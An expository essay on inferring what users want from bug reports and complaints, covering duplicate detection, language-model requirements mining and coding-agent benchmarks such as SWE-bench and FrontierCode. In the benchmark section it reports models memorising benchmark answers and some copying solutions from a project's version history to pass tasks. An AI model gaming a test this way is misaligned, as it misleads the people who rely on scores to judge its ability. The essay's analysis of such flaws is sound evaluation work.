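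How well such searches work is uncertain. *Preventing Duplicate Bug Reports by Continuously Querying Bug Reports* argues that they often do very little, and notes that in some trackers more than 10 per cent of reports are marked as duplicates. *Duplicate Bug Report Detection* (2022) cites evidence that they have some effect. After Bugzilla, the tracking software that Mozilla uses, began suggesting possible duplicates in 2011, the duplicates that people still filed were less similar in wording and took longer to identify. Searching removes the obvious duplicates first, so an analyst can't assume that it removes a fixed share of all duplicates.

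The number of recorded duplicates also depends on the project. *GitBugs* (Patil, Tao and Jadon, 2025) collects over 150,000 bug reports from nine projects. Duplicates made up 28.2 per cent of the reports for VS Code, a popular code editor, but only 2.0 per cent for HBase, a database system. VS Code may have more users who run into the same bug, or HBase's developers may be less careful about marking duplicates, but the percentages alone can't show which explanation is right.

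Software can look for duplicates that developers missed, but it also makes mistakes. When Patil and colleagues tested a program that compares the meaning of bug summaries, its ten closest matches included about 61 per cent of the known duplicates. Each unrecognised duplicate lowers the estimated reporting rate and makes one problem look like two.

Reports can also encourage other reports. If someone posts a link to a bug on a forum, twenty people may arrive to complain about it, including some who would never have written otherwise. The method would treat these as twenty independent reports, overestimate the reporting rate and so underestimate the number of unreported problems. Liu and colleagues similarly exclude private problems such as food poisoning because the people affected are likely to talk to one another. Comments from users with the same bug could replace some of the missing duplicates,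 but these users have already seen the first report, so their comments aren't independent either.

Problems of the same type can differ greatly in how often people report them. One faulty traffic light at a busy junction in Chicago received 162 reports, while most problems received one. A record is more likely to include problems that people report readily, so a reporting rate based on it may be too high for problems nobody has reported.

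Bug trackers have an advantage over city complaint lines because developers can often find the change that introduced a bug and its release date, which tells them when users could first have encountered the bug. Like the storm in New York, that date could be used to check the estimated delays. Reports probably arrive faster just after a release, when the keenest users install it, so the check would also show whether it is reasonable to assume a steady rate.

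None of these methods works for a group that never reports anything. The duplicate method needs a first report to identify a problem and start counting days, and weighting needs at least one response to weight. In the survey of feedback habits described earlier, nobody under 18 had posted on a product forum, so no calculation on those forums' posts could recover what users of that age wanted. An analyst could assume that they have the same problems as young adults, but could not test this with the data.

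### What outside data would add

Even a little information from outside the complaint record can help a great deal. Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, combined 9.6 million reports to New York's 311 service with about a million government inspections of streets, parks, restaurants and other places. The reports covered 139 types of problem, but the inspections covered only five. The researchers tried to exclude inspections prompted by complaints, because these would have the same bias as the complaints. For rats, they kept only inspections in which inspectors went through an area block by block.

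They trained a model on both reports and inspectors' ratings to learn how reports related to actual conditions. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the inspectors' ratings, compared with 0.10 for a model trained on reports alone. Inspections were most useful where reports also contained some information about conditions, which suggests that a company should add outside data to its complaints rather than replace them.

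Usage logs can provide some of the information for software that inspections provide for streets. The calendar's logs might show how many recurring meetings moved when an organiser changed time zone, how many invitees this affected, and how often somebody moved a meeting back by hand or failed to join at the new time. Logs include people who would never complain, and they give the company the total number of people affected, which it needs to calculate a reporting rate. But they don't record why someone missed a meeting, and they leave out anyone without an account.

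Interviews can uncover problems that nobody has put into words, including problems affecting people who don't appear in the logs, such as the interpreter. A dozen interviews can't show how common a problem is, but the company can use them to decide what to ask in a survey of randomly chosen invitees. The company could then estimate from the survey how many people hold each view.

Some people won't answer the survey, so their opinions may again be missing not at random. But this time the company knows how many people it asked, so it can calculate limits. Suppose that, according to the logs, 2,000 invitees had a meeting moved, and 40 of them complained. If the company knows nothing about the rest, the share who want meetings to stay put could be anything from 2 to 100 per cent. Now suppose it surveys 200 of the 2,000 at random, 120 answer, and 90 say that meetings should stay put. The share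 of the sample who want this is then between 45 per cent, if all 80 who didn't answer disagree, and 85 per cent, if they all agree. Sampling error would widen the range by several points at each end. To narrow it, the company would do better to telephone those 80 people than to send the same questionnaire to another 200.

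## Extracting requirements from issue reports and chats

To use the calendar's record, someone has to turn forty-three messages and a line of chat into statements a developer could build from. The fourth premise is that a person or a machine can do this. Language models now write fluent requirements from almost any text, which makes the wrong ones harder to notice.

Requirements mining usually takes seven steps: collect the text, remove what is irrelevant, classify the rest, group duplicates, link the items to code and past decisions, restate them as requirements, and rank the results. Three invented tickets from the calendar's record can serve as a test.

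| Ticket | Text | Type the sender chose |
|---|---|---|
| Lock button | "Monday planning jumped from 10:00 to 15:00 when our organiser moved to New York. Please add a button to lock the time zone." | Feature request |
| Consultant | "My client call has always stayed at ten, wherever I am. Will it stay that way?" | Question |
| Capitals | "STOP MOVING MY MEETINGS" | Bug |

### Collecting and filtering

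When Li and colleagues showed their account of feedback handling to ten of the practitioners they had interviewed, a few said their organisations often combined two of the steps, ranking and checking one channel against another. The order of the steps still matters because each step can use only what the previous one kept.

*User Feedback in the AppStore* gives an early estimate of what share of reviews a filter should keep. In 2012, Pagano and Maalej collected 1.1 million reviews of 1,100 popular apps from Apple's store, and both read a random sample of 1,100 reviews. About 31 per cent of the sample contained a bug report, a complaint about something specific or a request, which they grouped together as requirements. Praise appeared in 75 per cent. Half of all the reviews collected were no longer than 61 characters, which leaves little room to explain a need.

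Another 22 per cent of reviews described a situation in which the app had proved helpful. Pagano and Maalej counted these as user experience rather than requirements, but someone who explains why a feature helps is also naming behaviour that a rewrite should keep. The consultant's ticket is one such explanation. It contains no complaint or request for change, so a filter for problems and requests might discard it, along with the evidence that anyone relies on the present behaviour.

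### Why a third of the "bugs" were not bugs

The tickets that pass the filter need sorting into bug reports, feature requests and questions. Trackers already give each report a type, but *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (Herzig, Just and Zeller, 2013) showed how unreliable it can be. Herzig read 7,401 reports marked as fixed in five open-source Java projects and gave each a type according to written rules. Without seeing the new types, Just re-read the 3,093 reports whose original type Herzig thought was wrong, and the two settled their 340 disagreements together. The work took 725 hours.

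The trackers had the wrong type for 42.6 per cent of the reports. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8 per cent were something else, including improvements to features that already worked (9.0 per cent of all reports filed as bugs), changes to documentation (5.1 per cent) and new features (3.9 per cent). Nobody re-read the reports whose type Herzig had judged correct, so the true figures under the same rules could be higher.

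Herzig and colleagues suspect that reports are misclassified mainly because users and developers see problems differently. The reporter picks the type, and users tend to regard every problem as a bug. Many trackers also default to "bug". Developers understand the cause better but have little reason to correct the type once they have solved the problem. The range of types available matters too. In the two projects whose tracker offered few alternatives to "bug", 57 and 60 per cent of feature requests had the wrong type, compared with at most 9 per cent in the other three.

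Calling something a bug implies a view of what the software was meant to do. One user of the Tomcat web server reported that it ignored a setting. The developers corrected the spelling of the setting's name in the documentation, so Herzig and colleagues reclassified the report as a documentation problem. The user had presumably copied the name from the documentation, so from their point of view the program was at fault.

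The researchers' rules also assume a view of intent. They classed a request to make a feature match its specification as an improvement, whereas Google's tracker defines a contradiction with the documentation as a bug. Under Google's definition, they would probably have found a smaller share of false bugs. The rules also depend on what developers did about a report, and the sample leaves out reports developers refused to act on, where disagreements about intent are likely to be sharpest. The corrected types are therefore a better guide to the work developers did than to whether the reporter's expectation was reasonable.

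The ticket in capitals is a bug report if the designers meant meetings to stay in the time zone where the organiser created them, and a request for different behaviour if they meant meetings to move to the organiser's current time zone. A program can't classify the ticket without knowing which they intended, and that is what the company wants to learn from the record.

Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, tested how well five small open models reproduce people's classifications. They measured the result with the *F1 score*, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

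F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

The best model, Llama 3, scored 0.74 at sorting 512 app reviews into bug reports, feature requests or neither, measured against labels assigned by people. The best score fell to 0.55 on 1,278 reviews in which the models had to name the quality at issue, such as speed, security or ease of use. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and today's leading models are much stronger and would probably score higher. But a higher score would mean closer agreement with the people who labelled the reviews, whatever their view of intent.

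### Grouping complaints and finding decisions

A program that groups tickets by meaning would probably put the lock-button ticket with the one in capitals, since both are about meetings that moved. That may be a mistake, because the person who wrote in capitals might have a manager who keeps rescheduling, or might have written just after the clocks changed. Once grouped, the ticket counts as one of forty complaints about time zones, and nobody has a reason to reread it.

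The next step is to find out what developers decided about each group of complaints. Dąbrowski and colleagues tested two larger models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on records from the Rust programming language. They chose nine project goals, each with a GitHub tracking issue and a chat discussion. The discussions contained 80,642 messages in total. For each goal and each issue, the model had to pick the five most relevant chat passages. At its best, GPT-5.5 picked relevant passages 91 per cent of the time for issues and 73 per cent for goals.

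The researchers gave the model a discussion that already belonged to the right goal, which made the search easier than it would be in a company's whole chat archive. They also couldn't measure how many relevant passages it missed, because nobody had a complete list. The lower score for goals is a concern for anyone trying to recover intent. The purpose of a conversation seems harder to identify than its topic, because an issue describes a task in much the same words that developers use in chat, while a goal describes a purpose they may not mention as they work.

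Developers also make decisions in the comments on issue reports. *Evaluating Language Model Applications for Identifying Solution-Related Content in Issue Report Discussions* (Saha, Sun and Chaparro, 2025) uses 356 Firefox issues in which researchers had marked the 788 comments, out of 4,867, that proposed, assessed or described a solution. A version of Llama 3 trained on these examples reached an F1 score of 0.716 at finding these comments, and a combination of three programs reached 0.737. Models given only instructions did worse.

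Some of the errors came from misleading keywords or snippets of code, and others from missing context, because the programs judged each comment on its own. A comment such as "Fine, let's do it that way" may record the decision, but a reader needs the previous comment to know what was decided. The solution-related category also includes proposals that failed. In one of the Firefox issues, 13 people discussed a fault in the address bar, tried several solutions without success and left the issue inactive for nearly a year. Even if a program marks all their proposals as solution-related, the reader still has to work out which one the project adopted.

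For the calendar, a model would almost certainly link the chat message "keep local time" to all three tickets, but that would not make the message any less ambiguous.

### Writing the requirement

Many researchers ask the model for a user story in the form "As a [role], I want [goal] so that [reason]". In *From Reviews to Requirements*, three models wrote 9,000 such stories from 1,000 reviews of health apps. A program scored them above stories by human experts on most criteria, including whether each story covered a single feature. The models did slightly worse at making each story different from the others. Each model had to write exactly one story per review, so ten people with the same complaint could produce ten near-identical requirements that somebody then has to group.

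Dąbrowski and colleagues also asked their five small models to write a structured specification based on 90 reviews. One of the researchers scored all the results on a five-point scale. They averaged 4.0 for covering what the reviews contained and 3.8 for clarity, but only 3.0 for fidelity, because the models sometimes added requirements that no review had mentioned.

An invented requirement is easier to catch if every requirement comes with the words it is based on. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) describes LENS, a program that supplies those words. The researchers used it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on transcripts of 12 interviews of about an hour each at the cybersecurity company eSentire. LENS found every requirement on the researchers' list, and 73 per cent of the requirements it extracted were on the list,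 giving an F1 score of 0.84.

That score is for the best of four settings that control how varied the model's output is. With the worst setting, precision was 41 per cent. The published percentages also imply that the list contained only about 16 requirements, so one or two more mistakes would have changed the scores noticeably. Requirements are also easier to extract from interviews than from complaints, because an interviewer can ask what the speaker means.

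Feature requests often leave out what a developer needs to know. *Demystifying Feature Requests* (K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues, 2025) examines 100 requests to the developers of the Android apps for Mastodon, a social network, and Signal, a messaging service. Two of the researchers judged 57 of the requests incomplete. The team then gave GPT-4o a test set of 70 requests, 40 of them incomplete. Without examples to follow, the model found all 40 with a precision of 0.57, which means it called every request incomplete (40/70 = 0.57). When the researchers looked again at the apparent false alarms, they found most of the model's objections reasonable, so perhaps a strict enough reader would find any short request incomplete.

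GPT-4o was better at asking for the missing information. The researchers judged that 164 of its 167 clarifying questions addressed the defect in the request. But the researchers' own questions were mostly about unclear words and missing details, whereas the seven Signal developers they interviewed first asked why the person wanted the feature. Language models may also struggle to keep such a conversation going. Jin and Fang (2026), in *ReqElicitGym*, tested seven models as interviewers in 101 website projects and found that they had limited skill at uncovering requirements the client had not stated.

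Someone must also be available to answer questions about a request. The Mastodon requests took an average of 254 days from submission to completion, and the Signal requests took 599. The people who wrote the calendar's oldest tickets may have changed jobs since.

Ranking comes last, so errors from every earlier step affect it. Suppose the filter keeps 80 per cent of the relevant tickets, the classifier labels 75 per cent of those correctly, and 80 per cent of the resulting requirements are faithful to the text. If the mistakes are independent, only 48 per cent of the relevant tickets (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8) end up as faithful requirements. These errors aren't visible in a ranked list, where "Meetings stay in the time zone where the organiser created them" might appear at the top with forty votes even if none of the forty people asked for that rule.

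### Taking the proposed fix for the need

A literal reader would turn the first ticket into "The calendar shall provide a button that locks a meeting's time zone". The sender seems to want Monday planning to stay at ten, and suggested a button to achieve that. The button would be unnecessary if the calendar never moved the meeting, and otherwise would help only when the organiser remembered to press it.

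Herzig and colleagues describe a Tomcat issue report that came with a patch adding a new programming interface called SSOValve. A developer, Remy Maucherat, rejected both the patch and the idea, and instead reorganised existing code so that other programmers could extend it. The report is still labelled as fixed. Anyone who relied on the request and this label would record a requirement for an interface that the project had rejected.

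The Signal developers started with the purpose of a request. They said one question they ask is "Is there another way to solve the issue?" One user had requested a built-in PDF viewer to read documents without saving unencrypted copies. A viewer is one way to do that, but several developers doubted that it suited the app's mission. If a model extracts only "add a PDF viewer", the developers can discuss whether to add one, but not other ways to meet the user's need.

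### Turning one person's case into a rule

User stories make it easy to generalise too far. Dąbrowski and colleagues illustrate the format with the review "add dark mode", which they turn into a story about using the app comfortably in low light. The review gives no reason. The reviewer might get migraines from bright screens, want to save battery power or like the look. The format has a place for a reason, so whoever writes the story is tempted to supply one. It also has a place for a role, but "As a user" doesn't specify which kind of user wants the feature.

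The consultant's ticket could become "As an organiser, I want recurring meetings to follow my time zone so that they fit my working day". But she mentioned only one call with one client. She may prefer to keep other meetings at a fixed hour in London, and she did not say what other organisers want.

Restating only her own case avoids the error, but a rule about one call is of little use to a developer rewriting a calendar, who has to generalise to some extent. How far depends on facts about other people that the ticket doesn't contain, such as how many organisers travel and whether the people they meet travel with them. A careful requirement would therefore include its evidence, which here is one organiser, one type of meeting and no known objection from the client.

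### Inferring what people want from what they reject

The ticket in capitals contains only an objection to what the calendar does now when an organiser changes time zone. That would identify what the sender wants only if there were one alternative. The calendar could instead keep the original hour, ask the organiser to choose, or propose a new time and wait for the invitees to accept, and the sender might be happy with any of these.

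Complaint records contain many more objections than proposals. In Pagano and Maalej's sample of app reviews, 13.3 per cent named something the writer disliked and 10 per cent reported a bug, while 6.9 per cent asked for a missing feature and 1.2 per cent for a particular improvement. Negative reviews also tended to omit how the writer had been using the app, a detail that might have helped narrow down what behaviour the writer wanted instead.

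A requirement about what the system must not do stays closer to this kind of evidence. For example, the company could write "The calendar must not change the hour for invitees just because the organiser's settings have changed". A developer can test software against this requirement without knowing which alternative people prefer, although someone must choose one before building it. The requirement depends on the lock-button ticket, because the ticket in capitals mentions neither invitees nor settings.

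### Starting from the running code

Another approach is to ignore complaints and recover a specification from the program. *From Black Box to Blueprint* (Palanisamy and Thiagarajan, 2025) describes an experiment by the consultancy Thoughtworks on a client's old system, which had about 350 screens and 650 database tables. Part of the system survived only as compiled files that people can't easily read. The team used language models to combine evidence from the screens, the database and those files into a plain-language specification for one small part of the system. In one part of the work, they narrowed more than 4,000 functions to about 40 that mattered.

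The models invented explanations, particularly when they had to analyse hundreds of functions at once, so the team recorded where each statement came from and checked it against at least two independent sources. The team also told a model what they hoped to find. Its answers then favoured that result, and the team had to start again without the hint. Asking a model for evidence that meetings should stay at ten carries the same risk.

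System administrators and users then reviewed the specification with the team to confirm the intended functionality. This is a better check than most requirements-mining studies include, because the people consulted depended on the system. But the client hired another firm for the full project, so the team never found out whether the method would work on the rest of the system. Palanisamy and Thiagarajan also do not report how many corrections the users made.

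Long-time users can confirm that a description of a system is accurate without considering whether they like what the system does. The calendar's users would recognise the rule "When the organiser changes time zone, keep the hour on the organiser's clock", though forty of them would also say they hate it. A specification recovered from code therefore includes the system's faults.

Code and complaints can still be useful together. The company could recover the time-zone rule from the code, compare it with the tickets, and focus its questions on where the two conflict.

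### Whether anyone wanted the requirement

According to *DeepQuali* (2026), checking that requirements meet stakeholders' needs is the least automated phase of requirements work, and most evaluations compare a model's judgements with those of experts. The table lists who did the judging in the studies of language models.

| Study | What they judged | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Dąbrowski and colleagues | Types of app review | Researchers who had labelled the reviews |
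| Dąbrowski and colleagues | Quality of specifications | One of the study's authors |
| Saha and colleagues | Whether a comment concerned a solution | Researchers who had labelled the issues |
| K C and colleagues | Missing information and clarifying questions | Two of the study's authors |
| *From Reviews to Requirements* | Quality of user stories | Three practitioners hired online, and a program |
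| Sivakumar and colleagues | Stated requirements | One author, whose list company experts had checked |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Requirements that LENS inferred | Two company experts |

None of these studies asked the people who wrote the reviews, issues or requests whether the result was what they wanted. A high score means that a program's output was close to the judges' interpretation of the text. If two researchers and a model all turn the lock-button ticket into a requirement for a button, the model gets a perfect score even though the requirement is wrong.

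Sivakumar and colleagues came closest, because their experts worked at the company and had not helped to write the study. LENS inferred requirements that nobody had stated in the interviews, and on average the experts rated 75 per cent of them useful for saving time. One suggestion was to transcribe and screen recordings of analysts' calls automatically, so that team leads would spend less time listening to them. Team leads might well find this useful, but the analysts whose calls the software would assess are also stakeholders and might not want it.

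In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) asked 26 software students and professionals to write five requirements each for a new programming tool, then compare their own wording with GPT-4o's revisions. Participants typically rated the revisions as better at expressing what they meant. In 43 per cent of cases the revision included something important that they had not mentioned, and in 5 per cent it introduced an error. Participants mentioned a loss of meaning or focus in nine comments.

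The participants may have wanted some of the additions all along and adopted others as good ideas when they saw them, but the ratings don't show which were which. Mircea and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which fifty people submitted ideas for software projects and rated the requirements GPT-4 wrote from them as closer to their intentions than those a human expert wrote. Language models can therefore do well when stakeholders are the judges. But the participants in both studies had described their own ideas for the study and were available to respond, while a person who sent an angry ticket three years ago had a different purpose and may not remember it.

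The company could run a small test of this kind on the calendar's tickets by sending each restated requirement to the person who wrote the original ticket and asking whether it was what they meant. It could also ask the sender of the first ticket whether the button would still be useful if Monday planning stayed at ten.

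## Coding agents that must infer intent from an issue report

A coding agent usually works from an issue report without asking the person who filed it whether it has understood. Researchers have tested agents this way many thousands of times, mostly to compare them. They use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and in the best-known benchmarks each task comes from a real issue report. The agent reads the report and changes the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes automated tests. The people who fixed the original problem wrote those tests, so the tests reflect what the project's maintainers accepted as a solution. An agent's score therefore depends partly on how often it can work out from a complaint what the maintainers wanted.

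### How SWE-bench turns complaints into tasks

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, the benchmark that later ones copied. They collected about 90,000 *pull requests* (proposals to merge changes into a project's shared code) from 12 popular Python projects. They selected those that had been merged, resolved an issue report and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept a pull request as a task only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed afterwards. They also dropped tasks whose software would not install or run. This left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the original pull requests.

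The agent receives the text of the report, which averages 195 words, and a codebase that averages 438,000 lines. It doesn't see the tests. Its change must pass the tests that failed before the original fix, and others that check that existing features still work. In 60 per cent of the tasks, only one test went from failing to passing, so that test alone defines the behaviour the maintainers wanted. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved just under 2 per cent of the tasks.

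Every report in SWE-bench led a project to change its code. None was closed as intended behaviour, so an agent can safely assume that something needs to change. SWE-bench therefore doesn't test whether an agent can recognise when the software is already right, which is a large part of interpreting complaints. An agent working through a company's tracker can't assume that a change is needed, even when a report is labelled "bug", since Herzig and colleagues found that a third of such labels were wrong.

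### Two reviews of the reports and tests

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the first large check of these tasks. Ninety-three Python developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers on each. They rated from 0 to 3 how poorly the report specified the problem and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI flagged a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. It flagged 38.3 per cent of the tasks for underspecified reports and 61.1 per cent for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3 per cent of the tasks for these or other reasons and chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2 per cent of the new set, up from 16 per cent of the original tasks.

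One reviewer's objection was enough to flag a task, so these shares are higher than a typical reviewer's own. The average reviewer must have found between 13 and 38 per cent of the reports underspecified, depending on how often the three agreed. The reviewers may not have known the projects, and may have found some reports vague that a maintainer would have understood. But all these reports had led to a merged fix with tests, so the average report in a tracker is probably vaguer.

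By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9 per cent, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, although all of these had passed the 2024 review. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required particular implementation details, and in another 18.8 per cent they checked functions that the task description didn't mention.

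The auditors had picked tasks that a model kept failing, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the other 362. Even so, the 82 flawed tasks make up 16 per cent of the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other companies to do the same, because of these flaws and because models had seen some of the answers during training.

### An open question and a hidden name

An agent can write a sensible change and still fail because the issue report didn't make clear what the maintainers wanted. It can also fail on a clear report if the tests accept only one of several good solutions. Only the first kind of failure is evidence of how much intent can be inferred from a complaint.

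A user of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, reported that one function accepts a setting called `copy` but ignores it, and ended the report by asking, "Is there anything I am missing?" OpenAI notes that an agent would first have to decide whether the behaviour was intended. If it was a mistake, the agent could make the setting work. Otherwise, it could correct the documentation or remove the setting. The project's maintainers decided to keep ignoring the setting, warn anybody who used it and remove it two versions later.

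Nothing in the user's report points to that decision. The test also checks the exact wording of the warning, which the developers had settled in a discussion that the agent can't see. OpenAI uses the case to illustrate overly specific tests, but a test that accepted any wording would still fail an agent that had made the setting work, even though that is a reasonable response to the complaint.

A report about Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, was much clearer. A user complained that Pylint's program for drawing diagrams of code ignored the types programmers had declared. The user gave a short example and wrote that the diagram should show "something like : `a : String`". The user's code calls the type `str`, which leaves a little room for doubt, but an agent can tell what to build.

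The developers' fix happened to include a new function named `get_annotation`, and their tests load that function by name. If an agent produces the right diagrams using a function with another name, the tests stop with an error before checking any diagram. OpenAI found that many valid solutions failed this way, so these failures don't show that the agents misread the complaint.

Some mismatches arise because complaints and code changes don't correspond one to one. In SymPy, an algebra library, one pull request fixed three reports about the same function, but the benchmark gave agents the text of only one. Models often fixed the problem in that report and then failed the tests for the other two. Conversely, someone who used the linked code change to infer what that report's author wanted would wrongly include two requests that came from other people.

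### Answers the models had already seen

The projects in SWE-bench are public, and AI companies train their models on public code. To find out how much of the benchmark models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks. All three could reproduce the fix or exact details of the report for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the report and the fix, including line numbers.

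GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests need a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the report doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

A model that remembers the fix doesn't have to infer anything from the complaint. If it remembers the answers to a share *m* of the tasks and can work out a share *g* of the rest, its score is

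m + (1 − m) × g.

A model that remembers no answers and works out 80 per cent of the tasks gets the same score as one that remembers the answers to half of them and works out 60 per cent of the rest. This makes it impossible to tell the two apart by score alone. The problem is worst for tasks whose reports omit something essential, which are also the tasks that would reveal most about inference. Having seen the answer gives a model a large advantage on these tasks, whereas a good model can solve a clearly described task either way.

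Some prior knowledge is legitimate. An experienced Django contributor knows the project's naming conventions, which help with new reports too, but no contributor knows what a future release will contain. Remembered answers can't help the company with the calendar, because nobody has written the fix yet.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 after another audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated screen flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent of the public tasks, while a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4 per cent broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI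 coding test is broken* gives the example of a task description that specified one space where the hidden test expected two.

If 249 tasks were broken, 482 were sound. A score of 80.3 per cent means about 587 passes, so the best model must have passed at least 105 of the broken tasks. Weak tests that let incomplete fixes through explain some of these passes, but the engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. In other cases the model may have guessed a hidden requirement correctly or known the answer. The Decoder reports that some models had copied solutions from a project's version history.

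OpenAI says the flaws arose because people wrote the issue reports and pull requests to work with one another, often over long exchanges, and wrote the tests to check one particular change. In its first audit, OpenAI used the term "wide tests" for tests of behaviour that the description didn't mention. In the second, it called the same problem "underspecified prompts", which places the fault in the description instead of the test. Which of the two is at fault depends on what a competent reader should have been able to infer from the description, and the benchmark was supposed to measure that ability.

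### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

A project may reject code that passes its tests. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, cite experiments by the evaluator METR in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote changes that human maintainers would have rejected. For their own benchmark, Lu and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, asked more than 20 open-source maintainers to write down what a change would need before they would merge it. Each task took a maintainer over 40 hours.

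FrontierCode's task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and agents have to infer the rest from the codebase, as a human contributor would. Each task has a list of criteria, some of which are *blockers*, and the maintainer would refuse any change that failed one of these. An agent that fails any blocker scores zero for the task. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. To avoid failures like the one over `get_annotation`, a language model adapts the tests to the names an agent has chosen. The maintainers also try to write a valid solution different from their own, and if it fails, the criteria are too rigid.

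One task is to add a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly. Users would see the same text either way, but the change failed a blocker because the maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the function in case someone later changed where warnings are sent.

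Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes maintainers' criteria that cover correct behaviour, damage to existing functions, building and style, and the project's conventions. FrontierCode therefore measures how well an agent infers the maintainers' intent. The person who reported a problem may agree with a maintainer on what the program should do, but the benchmark doesn't include the reporter's view. Maintainers also selected the tasks, including some that began as freeform requests, so an agent may be reading instructions from somebody who knows the code well, which are often easier to interpret than a stranger's complaint.

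Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds criteria for thoroughness. For example, if the description mentions a bug that also exists in a related part of the code, the agent should fix both. In 80 per cent of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, compared with 60 per cent in the first version. Reviewers had often found subtle faults in the merged code. SWE-bench treats what maintainers accepted at the time as correct, whereas FrontierCode 2.0 relies on what they would accept after long reflection and an outside review. Their later judgement is probably better, but it may not match what anyone at the project intended when the problem first came up.

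When FrontierCode 2.0 launched, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 per cent, and no other model in Cognition's table reached 30 per cent. Those two models had scored about ten points higher on the previous version, and the others 19 to 27 points higher. Some of the drop may come from the additional unstated requirements. But the reference solutions in version 2.0 also change 89 per cent more lines of code on average, so the tasks would be harder even if the descriptions left nothing out.

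### Writing the requirement before the code

If vague reports cause failures, an agent might do better by first writing out what the report requires. Kuang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *REAgent*, built a system that does this. One agent explores the codebase and writes a requirement under nine headings, including the steps that reproduce the problem, the expected behaviour, the likely cause and the code to change. Another agent writes a patch from the requirement, along with ten test scripts. The system then calculates

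requirement score = test scripts passed ÷ test scripts written.

If the patch passes every script, REAgent submits it. If not, a third agent checks the requirement for conflicts with the issue report, omissions or ambiguities, and the system rewrites the requirement and tries again. It normally allows four rounds.

Kuang and colleagues tested REAgent on 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks, using two language models. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by REAgent and by Trae-agent, the strongest of the five existing methods they tried. SWE-bench Lite is a set of 300 tasks from the original SWE-bench, chosen to be more self-contained.

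| Benchmark | Trae-agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 | REAgent with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Trae-agent with Qwen-Plus | REAgent with Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 28 | 37 | 17 | 24 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 35 | 46 | 24 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 11 | 21 | 5 | 15 |

REAgent led Trae-agent by an average of 9 points and the five methods together by an average of 17. With DeepSeek, it cost $1.47 per solved issue, compared with $1.05 for Trae-agent. The researchers had switched off a part of Trae-agent that makes extra attempts, to limit costs and keep the comparison fair.

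Most of the gain seems to come from testing and rewriting. When Kuang and colleagues limited REAgent to one round with DeepSeek, it solved an average of 25.7 per cent of the tasks across the three benchmarks, compared with 24.7 per cent for Trae-agent. With four rounds, it solved 34.7 per cent. A written requirement may still make the later rounds productive, since it gives the system something to correct.

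In the researchers' main example, a Django report about compressed files ending in ".Z" didn't say what the software calls that type of compression. An agent working from the report alone guessed "Z" and failed. REAgent's requirement included the correct type, `application/x-compress`, and its patch passed. REAgent could look up this technical fact, but some missing details aren't in the code, such as whether scikit-learn's developers wanted to repair the `copy` setting or retire it.

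REAgent's score can't detect a misreading of the complaint that is repeated in the requirement, the patch and the tests, because the same system writes all three. If it wrongly inferred that the calendar's meetings should follow the organiser, it could write ten tests for that rule, pass them all and submit the patch. The benchmarks' own tests provided an independent check in the experiment, despite the flaws that OpenAI found in them, but a company with a vague ticket has no such tests.

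### Asking the user about examples

The benchmarks described so far don't let an agent ask questions, so they reward good guesses instead, even though a person's answer can supply information that isn't in the code or the report. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes TiCoder, which asks the user about small examples while it writes a function. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they give different results, and asks whether a particular result is right. The user can answer yes, no or undefined, and TiCoder discards the candidates that don't fit the answer.

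For example, a user asks for a program to "find the shared elements from two lists". TiCoder asks whether the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user says no, so the result shouldn't contain repeats. The user didn't have to notice the ambiguity in advance or know the technical term for it.

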